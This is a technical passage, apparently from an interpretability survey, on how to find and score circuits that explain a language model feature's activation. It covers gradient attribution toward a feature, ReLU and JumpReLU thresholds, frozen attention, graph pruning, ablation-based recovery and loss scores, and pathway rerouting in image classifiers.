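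Whichever explanation is right, an evaluation that restored these features would make the error nodes look unnecessary. A circuit without the error nodes could then score well on the output even though it can't compute the features by itself.

### Pathway rerouting in image classifiers

Optimising for the output can also lead a model to the same answer by a different internal route. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting and study it in image classifiers. They examine attribution maps, which rank an image's pixels by importance, rather than circuits. The usual insertion test keeps only the highest-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with a plain background and records the probability of the original class. The score averages this probability over several amounts of replacement.

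One method optimises for the insertion test directly. It learns five masks, which replace between 10% and 90% of the image, and adjusts each one to raise the class's logit. Each mask lies inside the next larger one, and the final map is their average. As expected, this method got the highest insertion scores.

To test whether the score still depended on the original computation, Zhang and McMillan identified the internal channels that supported the classifier's prediction on the full image. They removed channels one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most lowered the class's probability, until that probability had fallen by half. They then repeated the insertion test with these channels set to zero. If most of the score remains, the masked images are producing the class prediction through other channels.

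In another test, they ran the method on an all-black image and tried to make the classifier predict each of 999 classes. The image contained no evidence for any of them, so any success had to come from patterns the mask itself created.

The table gives results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, for two convolutional networks, with VGG16's figures first and ResNet50's second. ClipGrad is the proposed fix.

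| Method | Insertion score | Share of the score that survives | Success on black images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct optimisation | 0.729 / 0.849 | 0.793 / 0.822 | 94.7% / 97.1% |
| ClipGrad, strict version | 0.512 / 0.590 | 0.360 / 0.422 | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| ClipGrad, relaxed version | 0.566 / 0.626 | 0.423 / 0.458 | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Eight existing methods | 0.431–0.487 / 0.480–0.566 | 0.357–0.418 / 0.382–0.457 | Not reported |

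With direct optimisation, removing the channels that had supported the original prediction left about 80% of the score. Removing the same number of random channels from VGG16 left almost all of the score for every method, so the other methods' scores dropped because of the particular channels removed.

ClipGrad changes how the masks are optimised. At each step, the optimiser backpropagates to find which changes in the internal activations would raise the class's logit. The strict version blocks any change that would move an activation further from its value on the original image. The relaxed version blocks only increases in units that were inactive on that image. Neither version alters the classifier or fixes its activations during the test. Both lost part of the gain in insertion score, but largely removed the signs of rerouting and still scored higher than the eight existing methods.

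No single check was enough to detect the problem. On VGG16, another version of ClipGrad kept 0.424 of its score when the supporting channels were removed, which looked normal, but it succeeded on 95.2% of the black-image trials. On a vision transformer, where the researchers masked image patches instead of channels, the surviving share was 0.453 for direct optimisation and 0.397 for strict ClipGrad. Two existing methods had slightly higher shares than direct optimisation, so this check hardly separated good maps from bad ones. The black-image test still separated them, with success rates of 99.5% for direct optimisation and 0.1% for ClipGrad.

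The share that survives concerns a group of channels rather than one feature's activation, so it is not a measure of upstream faithfulness. It also has no cut-off above which a map counts as unfaithful, and setting channels to zero can put the network in states it never normally enters. All the experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show how often the same thing happens in circuits for language models. But a search that adjusts a circuit to maximise output faithfulness has a similar weakness, because its objective scores the original route no higher than another that gives the same output. By analogy with ClipGrad, one could penalise moving the target feature away from its clean activation. That would keep the feature active in the circuit, provided the circuit had to compute the activation itself.

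## Finding the circuit with gradients aimed at the feature

A search that ranks components by their effect on the output can discard the components that activate a feature. Ranking components by their effect on the feature avoids this. To do so, gradient methods only need to start the backward pass at the feature instead of at a logit.

### The attribution score

Let f be the target feature's activation and a the value of some earlier component. The gradient ∂f/∂a is the rate at which f changes as a changes. Multiplying it by a gives an attribution score:

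attribution = a · ∂f/∂a

This estimates how much f would fall if a went to zero. To estimate how much f would fall if a took its corrupted value, one multiplies the gradient by the difference between the runs:

attribution = (a(clean) − a(corrupted)) · ∂f/∂a

Suppose a is 6 in the clean run and 4 in the corrupted run, and the gradient is 0.5. The component's score is 3 against a baseline of zero but only 1 against the corrupted run, because most of its contribution is the same on both inputs. The zero baseline is better for explaining why the feature is active at all, and the corrupted baseline is better for explaining why it is active on this sentence but not on a similar one.

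A single backward pass gives the gradient for every component, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each. But a gradient measures the effect of a small change, and removing a component is often a large change.

Only components that can influence the feature receive a nonzero score. They must come earlier in the computation, at the same token or a preceding one. Attention heads in a transcoder feature's own layer can contribute to it in GPT-2, where each layer's attention runs before its MLP, but not in Pythia models, where the two run in parallel. Features of the same transcoder never contribute to one another at the same token, because they are all computed from the same input.

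A component that is inactive in the clean run scores zero against a zero baseline, but it can have a nonzero score against the corrupted run if it is active there. This matters for components that suppress the feature, since the feature may fire partly because they are inactive. Error nodes can also receive scores, and a high one means that part of the cause remains unexplained.

### The threshold problem

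A ReLU makes the activation an awkward place to start the backward pass. Suppose a feature f = max(0, u − 2) has a single input u, which is 1 in the corrupted run and 5 in the clean run. The activation is then 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, a true change of 3. The table shows the change predicted by multiplying different gradients by the change in u, which is 4.

| Gradient used | Value | Predicted change |
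|---|---|---|
| Of the activation, at the clean end | 1 | 4 |
| Of the activation, at the corrupted end | 0 | 0 |
| Of the activation, averaged along the path from 1 to 5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Of the pre-activation, at any point | 1 | 4 |

At the clean end the feature is active, so the gradient does not reflect the threshold and overestimates the change. At the corrupted end the feature is inactive, so the gradient is zero and every component scores zero, including those that could easily switch the feature on.

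The pre-activation is u − 2, which goes from −1 to 3. Its gradient correctly predicts this change of 4, but the first unit of that change only brings the feature up to its threshold and adds nothing to the activation. When the feature is active, taking the gradient of the activation or the pre-activation gives the same scores. Only the pre-activation gives useful scores when the feature is inactive, which a researcher may need to find out what is keeping it off.

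Integrated gradients handles the threshold by averaging the gradient along the path between the two values. Arora and colleagues apply it to one component at a time, moving that component in small steps towards its clean value and leaving the rest of the input unchanged. They use it for the logit difference and for edges between neurons, where the target is the later neuron's activation. The method therefore works on a feature without modification.

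The accuracy of the average depends on the number of steps. Arora and colleagues used ten, each requiring a backward pass. In the example, ten equal steps to the clean value give 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 and so on up to 5. Two of these points lie below the threshold, so the average gradient is 0.8 and the predicted change is 3.2 instead of 3.

Transcoders that use a JumpReLU cause a further problem. They include those that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained on two of Anthropic's models in *Circuit Tracing*. A JumpReLU outputs zero up to a threshold and the full pre-activation above it, so the activation jumps at the threshold. If the threshold is 2 and the pre-activation goes from 1 to 5, the activation goes from 0 to 5. The gradient is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so integrated gradients predicts a change of 3 and misses the jump of 2. Adding more steps doesn't help, because the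 gradient on either side of the jump doesn't depend on the jump's height.

### Making contributions add up

With transcoders in place of the MLPs, one can avoid most of these approximations. If an earlier feature s and a later feature t are active at the same token, s contributes

a(s) × (decoder vector of s · encoder vector of t)

to the pre-activation of t through the residual stream. The dot product measures how well the direction that s writes matches the direction that t reads. It depends only on the weights, so if it is 0.5, s contributes 3 whenever its activation is 6, apart from a rescaling described below. Ge and colleagues infer that a feature's main cause on one input will usually activate it on other inputs too, unless something there suppresses it.

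Contributions from other tokens pass through attention heads. A head computes a weight for each earlier token, then sums information copied from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The copying is linear, but the computation of the weights is not, so researchers freeze the attention pattern by holding the weights at their values on the input being explained. A contribution through a head is then the same kind of product as before, except that the head transforms the decoder vector and the result is multiplied by the attention weight.

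The one remaining nonlinear step comes before each block, where the model rescales the residual stream according to its size. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the scaling factor as a constant, and Ameisen and colleagues freeze it along with the attention pattern. The pre-activation of t is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes, plus constants. One backward pass from t gives all of these contributions.

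Freezing also works without transcoders. Arora and colleagues use RelP, which freezes the attention patterns, the scaling factors and part of each neuron's activation function, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities. RelP needs one backward pass instead of ten and found better circuits than integrated gradients in almost all of their comparisons. But they scored those circuits on the logit difference, so it remains unclear which method is better at finding a feature's causes.

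Their experiments also distinguish a neuron's direct effect on a later neuron from its total effect, which includes routes through the MLPs in between. To get the direct effect, they stop the gradient at those MLPs. Edges in a circuit should show direct effects, because otherwise a chain of three neurons would also add an edge from the first to the last.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the contributions are exact only while the attention patterns and scaling factors stay fixed. If removing a feature would make a head attend to a different token, the feature's contribution doesn't include that effect. More generally, a frozen pattern shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to a particular token.

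Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which this removes nearly the whole explanation. The text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". Their method connects the earlier "Sally" directly to features that promote the word "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the current word.

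They report the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The method traces the answer "B" to a feature that fires on tokens following "(b)", but this doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. On further investigation, they found three features that seemed to fire on correct answers and that affected the output under intervention.

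How much this matters depends on the behaviour. Changes in attention patterns played only a small part in the refusal experiments by Cheng and colleagues. But if a feature fires because a head attended to the right earlier token, we need to explain separately why the head attended there.

### Hierarchical attribution

Researchers usually turn attribution scores into a circuit by running the whole backward pass and then discarding every node whose score is below a threshold. This can keep a node that influences the target only through discarded nodes. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a source contributes 1 to the target through ten intermediate features, each of which passes on 0.1. The source stays in the circuit, but all ten intermediate features drop out, so nothing connects the source to the target.

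Ge and colleagues' hierarchical attribution applies the threshold during the backward pass, which starts with a gradient of 1 at the target. Each node's score is its activation times the sum of the gradients arriving from later nodes. If the score is below the threshold, the method sets the node's gradient to zero, so the node passes no gradient to earlier nodes. In the example, the gradient stops at all ten intermediate features, so the source scores zero.

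The resulting circuit is consistent, because each node's score counts only routes that remain in the circuit. But the method can lose an important cause that acts through many weak routes, as the example shows. Lowering the threshold would restore the source but make the circuit larger.

The published pseudocode compares the signed score with a positive threshold, so it discards every node with a negative score, however large, and the circuit leaves out nodes that suppress the target. Comparing the absolute value of the score with the threshold would keep the nodes with large negative scores.

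In GPT-2 small, Ge and colleagues compared hierarchical attribution with the usual method on 20 examples of the task with the names, using 30 thresholds. Hierarchical attribution consistently recovered more of the logit for circuits of the same size. They didn't run this comparison with a feature as the target, although the algorithm accepts any node. For the two features described next, they instead inspected the direct contributions by hand.

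### A bracket feature in GPT-2 small

One of these features is in the attention output of layer 1 and fires on tokens inside square brackets. Ge and colleagues traced its activation on the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". The main contributor was an opening-bracket feature in the layer 0 transcoder. It supplied 104.1% of the activation at "1", 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3". On average, 83.8% of these contributions came through a single attention head.

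The figures exceed 100% because the activation is the sum of positive and negative contributions, which partly cancel. If the activation at "3" is 1 unit, the opening-bracket feature adds 3.142 units and everything else subtracts 2.142. Most of the suppression comes from a closing-bracket feature, which responds to the inner bracket that has just closed and acts mainly through the same head. No bracket has closed yet at "1" or "2", so the small excess there must come from other negative contributions.

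With the attention pattern frozen, a circuit that kept only the opening-bracket feature would make the target about three times as active at "3" as it really is. It would probably also make the target fire at "4", which is outside all the brackets. An explanation of this feature therefore has to include the closing brackets, which hierarchical attribution as published would discard.

The token "4" also shows why the pre-activation is useful. The feature should be inactive there, so a backward pass from its activation would give every component a score of zero. A backward pass from the pre-activation could show that the opening brackets raise it and the closing brackets lower it.

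The head attends to brackets whatever the current token is, which the researchers attribute mainly to a bias term in the head. Its attention to an opening bracket is strong at first and weakens as the text continues, so nearby brackets contribute more than distant ones.

### An induction feature and its attention

The other feature helps the model repeat text. Many language models contain induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The input was "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." The feature fires on the second "Web" and promotes "M" as the next token.

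One layer 0 feature that fires on "M" supplied 35.0% of the activation. Seven more features, which indicated either that the token was "M" or that it was a single capital letter, supplied another 33.0%. All eight were active at the first "M", and most of their contributions came through an induction head in layer 5. Together they account for 68% of the activation, but they don't explain why the head attended to the first "M".

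Ge and colleagues answered this with a separate attribution, whose target was the attention score. This is the number that a head computes for a pair of tokens before converting its scores into weights. It compares the states at the two positions, so it splits into contributions from pairs of features:

score(i, j) = sum over all pairs of a_p(i) × a_q(j) × w(p, q)

Here a_p(i) is the activation of feature p at the current token i, a_q(j) is the activation of feature q at the earlier token j, and w(p, q) depends only on the weights. The largest contributions came from pairing a "Web" feature at the second "Web" with a feature at the first "M" that fires when the previous token is "Web". The head therefore attended to a token that had followed "Web" before.

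They then traced the features for the previous token in the same way. These features got their information mainly through a layer 2 head that attends to the preceding token, and that head's attention depended on layer 0 features that encode position. The full explanation alternates between what the heads copied and why they attended where they did.

The two kinds of attribution use different units, so one can't add them. A head turns its scores into weights by comparing them across all the earlier tokens, so the effect of raising one score depends on the other scores. Even if a pair of features supplies most of the score for the first "M", there is no simple way to say how much of the target's activation the pair caused.

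The number of feature pairs is also a practical obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues report about a hundred active features per token, which would give around 10,000 feature pairs for each head and each pair of tokens. They add that the relevant computation may be spread over several heads, so studying one head at a time could be misleading.

### How attribution graphs are built

Ameisen and colleagues use frozen attention to build a graph of the model's whole computation on one input. The nodes are the active features, token embeddings, error nodes and the most likely output tokens. An edge is the direct contribution of one node to another, so the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation. The method runs a backward pass from each feature and each output token, so the complete graph shows the direct causes of every feature, including any that a researcher wants to explain.

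They use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the state at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the explanations. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path length from input to output was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. The ordinary transcoders produced one path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in layer 1.

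A short path may also omit real steps. In the graph from ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this, so if the model really works that way, the graph oversimplifies why the Denmark features are active.

Even for a short prompt, a graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it before reading it. Ameisen and colleagues first replace each edge with its absolute value and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting table of edges A. The influence of one node on another is the total strength of all paths between them, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges:

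B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The powers of A cover paths of one step, two steps and so on, and I is the identity matrix. Each row of B lists the influence of every node on one target. To rank the nodes, the method averages the rows for the output tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. It then keeps the highest-ranked nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence and prunes the remaining edges in a similar way. This typically removes about nine nodes in ten.

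Unlike hierarchical attribution, this ranking keeps strong suppressors, because it uses absolute values. If the opening and closing brackets were the only inputs to the bracket feature at "3", their edges of 3.142 and −2.142 would give them influences of about 59% and 41%. A node that raises the target by one route and lowers it equally by another has high influence but no net effect.

### How pruning removes a feature's causes

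The complete graph contains the right edges, but the ranking uses influence on the output, so it has the same weakness as the searches in the previous section. Suppose the target feature f supplies 5% of the input to the only output token, and another feature g supplies the other 95%. Two earlier features, p and q, supply 60% and 40% of the input to f.

| Node | Influence on the output | Influence on f |
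|---|---|---|
| g | 0.95 | 0 |
| f | 0.05 | – |
| p | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| q | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Pruning by influence on the output removes q first, then p. The graph may keep f but none of its causes, as in the circuit of Marks and colleagues, where the succession feature had no incoming edges.

The scores that researchers use to judge these graphs would barely change if f's inputs were lost. Ameisen and colleagues report a "completeness score", which is unrelated to completeness as a test of removal. It measures what share of the nodes' inputs comes from features and tokens in the graph rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes, weighting nodes by their influence on the output. Since f has little influence, the graph can lose all of f's inputs and still score well. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, while a looser setting left 236 nodes and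 a score of 0.87, but neither score measures how well the graph explains any particular feature.

For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes save computation by running backward passes only from the nodes that currently seem to have the most influence on the output. They may never run one from a feature with little influence, in which case the graph has no edges into that feature and omits its causes.

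Hanna and Ameisen's study suggests that this can affect features researchers care about. The researchers built attribution graphs for Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The largest model correctly continues with "an", and its graph contains features for "accountant", the word it seems to be planning to output. Across the task, only a small share of the influence between input and output passed through planning features, even when the model was right. They think much of the rest passed through features that only promote an article. Someone asking what activates the "accountant" features would therefore need to check that pruning by influence on the output hasn't removed those features' causes.

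### Pruning by influence on the feature

To prune for the feature instead, one ranks the nodes by the feature's row of B. In the example, p and q then come first, and g has no influence on the feature and drops out, as do all later layers. The edges don't change, so a complete graph needs no further backward passes. If the graph is built step by step, the search has to start at the feature and choose each new node by its influence on that feature.

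Weighting the nodes by their influence on the feature also changes the meaning of the completeness score, which then measures how much of the feature's explanation consists of features and tokens rather than errors. If most of the influence comes from error nodes, no pruning can produce a good explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found such a case when the model refused a scrambled-text request for malicious software. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features related to refusal.

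An earlier algorithm by Dunefsky and colleagues works this way. It starts with a transcoder feature and computes the contributions of all earlier features, heads and embeddings. It keeps the paths with the highest attributions, extends each one backwards by another step and repeats. Finally, it merges the paths into a graph, counting shared sections only once. The code is public. Because the algorithm ranks paths by signed attribution, it can miss strong suppressors.

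Newer software only partly supports aiming gradients at a feature. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that builds and prunes graphs using Ameisen and colleagues' method. In the version described, attribution starts from the most likely output tokens or from a function of the logits, such as a logit difference. The user can choose how much influence to keep when pruning, but the paper mentions no option for measuring influence on a feature.

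The library returns the full, unpruned table of direct effects, so a researcher can compute the feature's row of B with a few lines of code. This works only if the library has run a backward pass from the target and from the features that lead to it. The setting that limits the number of these passes could cause the library to skip the target, leaving it with no recorded causes.

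## Scoring a feature's circuit by ablation

Attribution scores estimate how a feature would change if a component changed. To measure the actual effect, a researcher has to change the component and run the model again. For a circuit meant to explain a feature's activation, the procedure is as follows.

1. Fix the feature, its layer and the token positions at which to read it.
2. Choose inputs on which the feature is active, and pair each with a similar input on which it is inactive. Set aside some pairs that play no part in finding the circuit.
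3. Run both inputs of each pair in full. Record the feature's value in each run, and store the output of every earlier component in the corrupted run.
4. Run the clean input again as far as the feature, with only the circuit intact and corrupted values on all other edges before the feature.
5. Recompute the feature from the resulting state and put its value into the recovery formula.
6. Repeat the run with only the circuit's edges corrupted, to measure how far the feature falls without them.
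7. Score random circuits of the same size in the same way, and report the results on the pairs from step 2 that played no part in the search.

The two inputs in a pair need the same number of tokens, because a replacement value only makes sense if its position plays the same role in both. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, edited their sentences by hand so that each position held the same type of word in every example. This limited them to 24 sentences of each kind. A single corrupted input may also be unrepresentative, so Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used three corrupted inputs for each clean one. They tested every circuit with the same three, which made their scores comparable.

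Random circuits show how much of a score comes from size alone. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. This is a fairly weak test, since random edges rarely form a path from the input to the target. When the target is a feature, the random edges should be drawn only from those before it, because later edges would count toward the circuit's size without being able to affect the feature.

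A harder test is to swap some of the circuit's edges for edges outside it. Geng and colleagues did this with Wang and colleagues' circuit for the task with the names. The original circuit gave the same answer as the full model 99% of the time. Swapping 5% of its edges lowered this agreement to about 95% on average, and swapping 20% lowered it to 66%. If swapping a fifth of the edges in a feature's circuit left the circuit's score unchanged, the score would be poor evidence that those particular edges belong in the circuit.

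The held-out pairs can also include inputs of a different kind from those used to find the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task and found one set of circuits on rarer words and another on more common words. In their largest model, the circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but those found on common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones.

### A worked example

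Suppose a feature's activation is 4.0 in the clean run and 0.5 in the corrupted run. It is 3.1 with only the circuit intact and 1.2 with the circuit removed. Then

recovery = (3.1 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.6 / 3.5 ≈ 74%

loss = (4.0 − 1.2) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 80%

Recovery is upstream faithfulness, and the loss is completeness with the feature's activation as the target. If all contributions were additive, the two figures would be equal. Here the circuit alone adds 2.6 and the rest of the network alone adds 0.7, for a total of 3.3. The remaining 0.2 appears only when both are intact.

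A loss much larger than the recovery would mean that the circuit depends on components outside it. If the recovery were much larger instead, that would suggest redundancy, because the outside components could supply much of what the circuit supplies.

### Scoring the same circuit on the output

To compute the output score, the evaluator has to continue the run past the feature and decide what the later components receive, because corrupting all of them would make the score zero.

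One option is to let every component after the feature compute normally from the input it receives. The score then measures whether the circuit before the feature is enough to produce the output when the later layers are intact. Another option is to propose a second circuit after the feature and corrupt everything outside both circuits. A low score could then come from either circuit, so it helps to score the later one separately, with the feature at its clean value.

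The same decision arises for some components in earlier layers. If the feature is at the fifth token and the model makes its prediction at the tenth, components at tokens six to ten can affect the output but not the feature. Leaving them clean may restore the output through a path that doesn't involve the feature.

A further complication is that later layers, when left to compute normally, can read the outputs of the circuit's components directly from the residual stream. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1.8 when only the upstream circuit is intact and the later layers compute normally. The output score is then 2.8/4, or 70%. This is close to the activation score of 74%, so the two scores seem to support a single consistent explanation.

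To test it, one can repeat the run while holding the feature at its corrupted value of 0.5. For an autoencoder feature in the residual stream, this means subtracting 2.6 times its direction from the state. If the logit difference falls only from 1.8 to 1.4, the output score is still 60%, and most of the circuit's effect on the output bypasses the feature.

### When the feature has a threshold

A circuit can restore much of what drives a feature without making it fire. Suppose the threshold is 1, and the pre-activation is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 0.9 with only the circuit intact. The circuit recovers 1.9/5, or 38%, of the pre-activation but 0% of the activation, because 0.9 is below the threshold. Any other circuit that recovered less than 40% of the pre-activation would also score 0% on the activation.

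The table shows how the scores change above the threshold. The clean activation is 3 with a ReLU, which subtracts the threshold, and 4 with a JumpReLU, which doesn't.

| Pre-activation with only the circuit | Recovery of the pre-activation | Recovery of the activation, ReLU | Recovery of the activation, JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 42% | 3% | 28% |
| 3.0 | 80% | 67% | 75% |

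With a JumpReLU, a tiny improvement in the circuit can raise the activation score by more than a quarter, so the pre-activation is better for comparing incomplete circuits. But later layers receive the activation, so a rise in the pre-activation that stays below the threshold doesn't affect them. Both scores are worth reporting.

The threshold can also make recovery and loss differ even when components don't interact. If contributions to the pre-activation are additive, removing this circuit lowers the pre-activation from 4 to 2.1, a loss of 38%, which equals the recovery. After the ReLU, however, the activation falls from 3 to 1.1, so the loss is 63% while the recovery is 0%.

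Sometimes it matters only whether the feature fires. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) argue in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that an explanation must either account for how strongly a feature fires or claim that the strength is irrelevant. They tested such claims by restricting each node to two values and measuring how well the model still did its task. In one of their circuits the strength clearly matters, because the model uses it to represent how deeply a list is nested. For such a feature, counting how often the circuit makes it fire would not be enough.

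### Replacement values

The choice of replacement values determines how much the circuit has to account for. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny model that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resampling, which leaves it in place.

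This largely explains why searches based on resampling had seemed to fail on such models. Conmy and colleagues had judged these searches against a list that included edges needed only under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the list that fits resampling, all three search methods they tested recovered the circuits perfectly.

A feature can have causes of this kind too. Suppose it fires on list items in Python code, and one of its inputs indicates that the text is code. If the corrupted input is also code, that indicator keeps its usual value whether or not it belongs to the circuit. Under zero ablation, leaving it out of the circuit sets it to zero, and the feature may never reach its activation threshold.

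What a mean removes also depends on the text it is averaged over. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences much like the task's own, while Gao and colleagues averaged over all the text used to train the model, so their circuits also had to supply information that the task's inputs share but other text usually lacks. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit for the task with the names scored higher with means than with resampled values, and that its score rose as they averaged over more sentences.

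Hanna and Mueller defend zero ablation for autoencoder features, although they consider it unprincipled for neurons. They argue that a feature is active only when part of the model's state differs from its average, so zero is its normal value. This seems right for most features, but they also found some that were active on almost all text, and zero is an unusual value for those.

A conclusion that rests on a small difference in scores can depend on the type of ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked at edges that the search had selected for only one range of word frequency. Under resampling, adding these edges raised accuracy by 0.016 to 0.029 more for that range than for the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under zero ablation the difference was at most 0.012, and under mean ablation it was not statistically significant. Zero and mean ablation also lowered accuracy overall, which makes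 small differences harder to detect, but the advantage under resampling probably came from the ablation method.

### Error nodes and free early layers

If error nodes keep their clean values in every run, the circuit's score includes whatever they contribute to the feature. Suppose keeping only the error nodes raises the activation in the example from 0.5 to 1.9, a recovery of 40%. Much of the score of a circuit of features and error nodes that recovers 74% may then come from nodes that nobody can interpret. One can report scores for the features alone, the error nodes alone and both together. The random circuits should include the same error nodes, since otherwise the comparison favours the proposed circuit.

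Deleting the error nodes from every run, including the clean one, changes the activation the circuit is scored against. If the clean activation drops from 4.0 to 3.2 without them and the corrupted value is still 0.5, a circuit that produces 3.1 recovers 2.6/2.7, or 96%, of the gap between the clean and corrupted values. Scored against the original model's clean activation, the same circuit recovers only 2.6/3.5, or 74%.

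Some evaluations also leave the early layers intact. Marks and colleagues did this for roughly the first quarter of the model because they reasoned that early features mostly detect which words are present and that no task is possible without that information. Hanna and Mueller left less of Pythia-70M intact, only the embeddings and layer 0, and in Gemma-2-2B they kept layers 0 to 2. They noticed that their circuits often lacked detectors for words that occurred in only one sentence.

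Leaving layer 0 intact is riskier when the target feature is in an early layer. For the bracket feature that Ge and colleagues traced, it would produce nearly the whole activation even if the circuit were empty.

If the early layers have to stay intact, they should also be intact in the baseline. Suppose they alone bring the example's activation to 2.5. A circuit that brings it to 3.1 then supplies 0.6 of the remaining 1.5, so its score is 40% instead of 74%.

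### Averages and scores above 100%

When there are many pairs of inputs, the score depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the clean and corrupted activations differ by 4 for one pair and 0.1 for another, and the circuit restores 3 and 0.3 respectively. Averaging first gives 3.3/4.1, or 80%. Dividing first gives 75% and 300%, whose average is 188%.

The order of averaging and dividing also affects scores on real data. Wang and colleagues averaged first and reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues divided first and got substantially higher figures, with a few sentences scoring in the tens of thousands of per cent. When the target is a feature, tiny denominators are easy to avoid by choosing only pairs whose activations differ by some minimum amount.

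Averaging first can also hide errors, because a circuit that recovers 20% of the feature's activation on one input and 180% on another can still score 100% overall. The 180% is no better than the 20%, since a score above 100% usually means the circuit is missing a component that suppresses the feature. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

An extreme example comes from Hanna and Mueller's study of garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to a structure that later turns out to be wrong. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, which fits the reading in which he signed the bill, or with "was", which makes the bill the subject of a new clause. Similarly, a full stop or "was" after "The guitarist knew the song" shows which reading is correct.

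In Pythia-70M, the circuit for the politician type had 65 autoencoder features and the one for the guitarist type had 155. Hanna and Mueller scored both circuits on the difference between the logits of the two continuations. They set features outside each circuit to zero but left the embeddings and layer 0 intact. They then calculated a ratio for each sentence and averaged the ratios. The scores were 3.48 for the politician type and 0.20 for the guitarist type.

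A score of 3.48 means the circuit moved the logit difference about 3.5 times as far as the full model did. Hanna and Mueller think the circuit lacked many features that favour the comma. When they lowered the threshold for including features, the scores moved slowly and unevenly towards 1, but getting close took many hundreds of features. Dividing first may also have contributed, because the sentences are ambiguous and the full model's preference may have been close to the fully ablated model's for some of them.

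The circuits were of low quality, but some of their features still affected the model's output. Hanna and Mueller turned up the features that detect subjects, turned off those that detect objects and adjusted those for the ends of clauses. This reversed the model's preference on the politician type, and the opposite changes reversed it on the guitarist type. Both effects also appeared in a larger set, with almost 8,000 sentences of each type. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

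Gao and colleagues avoided some mismatches in size by rescaling and shifting the logits after finding a circuit, although they say it is unclear whether this is principled. If the target is a feature, the same adjustment would hide how much of the activation the circuit restores, which the score should measure. A circuit that always restored half of the activation would score 100% instead of 50%.

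### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

Bayat Makou and colleagues call an evaluation source-level if it keeps every outgoing edge of a circuit's components, and edge-level if it keeps only the selected edges. They say most studies have evaluated circuits at the source level.

The extra edges can make a circuit much larger. Geng and colleagues used a benchmark that tests whole components, so they had to convert its circuits into circuits made of edges. To reproduce the benchmark's results, they kept every outgoing edge of each component, which increased one circuit from 30 edges to 587.

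Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect on a task in which the model sees five words, a sixth, ten unrelated words and then the first five again. The correct next word is the sixth. In the corrupted version, random words replace the repeated five. They ran the search method of Conmy and colleagues on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using words from four frequency ranges and a mixed set. Three searches for each combination of model and word set gave the 75 circuits.

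At the edge level, every circuit in the four larger models recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Removing a circuit's edges reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others. The gain of up to 85 percentage points from source-level evaluation therefore doesn't mean that the circuits were poor.

In the edge-level tests, the edges shared by the circuits for all five sets of words recovered between 14% and 71% of a full circuit's accuracy, depending on the model. Edges specific to one set recovered nothing by themselves. Source-level evaluation makes such differences hard to see, because two circuits with different edges become nearly identical if they involve the same components.

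Repeated searches on words of the same frequency also gave different circuits. Two of these circuits shared between 39% and 80% of the edges found in either, depending on the model, but performed similarly. A high edge-level score therefore shows that a set of edges is sufficient, but another set may work just as well.

Keeping extra edges can lower a score. When Miller and colleagues tested the indirect object identification circuit by keeping only its specified edges, instead of all the edges between its components, the recovered logit difference rose substantially. When they also restricted the edges to particular tokens, the median was well over 100%. The extra edges had probably been carrying signals that lowered the logit difference. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it wouldn't reveal an overshoot like this.

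The distinction matters most when the explanation of a feature involves a particular route. Suppose a researcher proposes that an attention head affects the feature only through a later neuron. Source-level evaluation also keeps the direct edge from the head to the feature, so a high score would not be evidence that the neuron is involved.

### Context distortion and misranking

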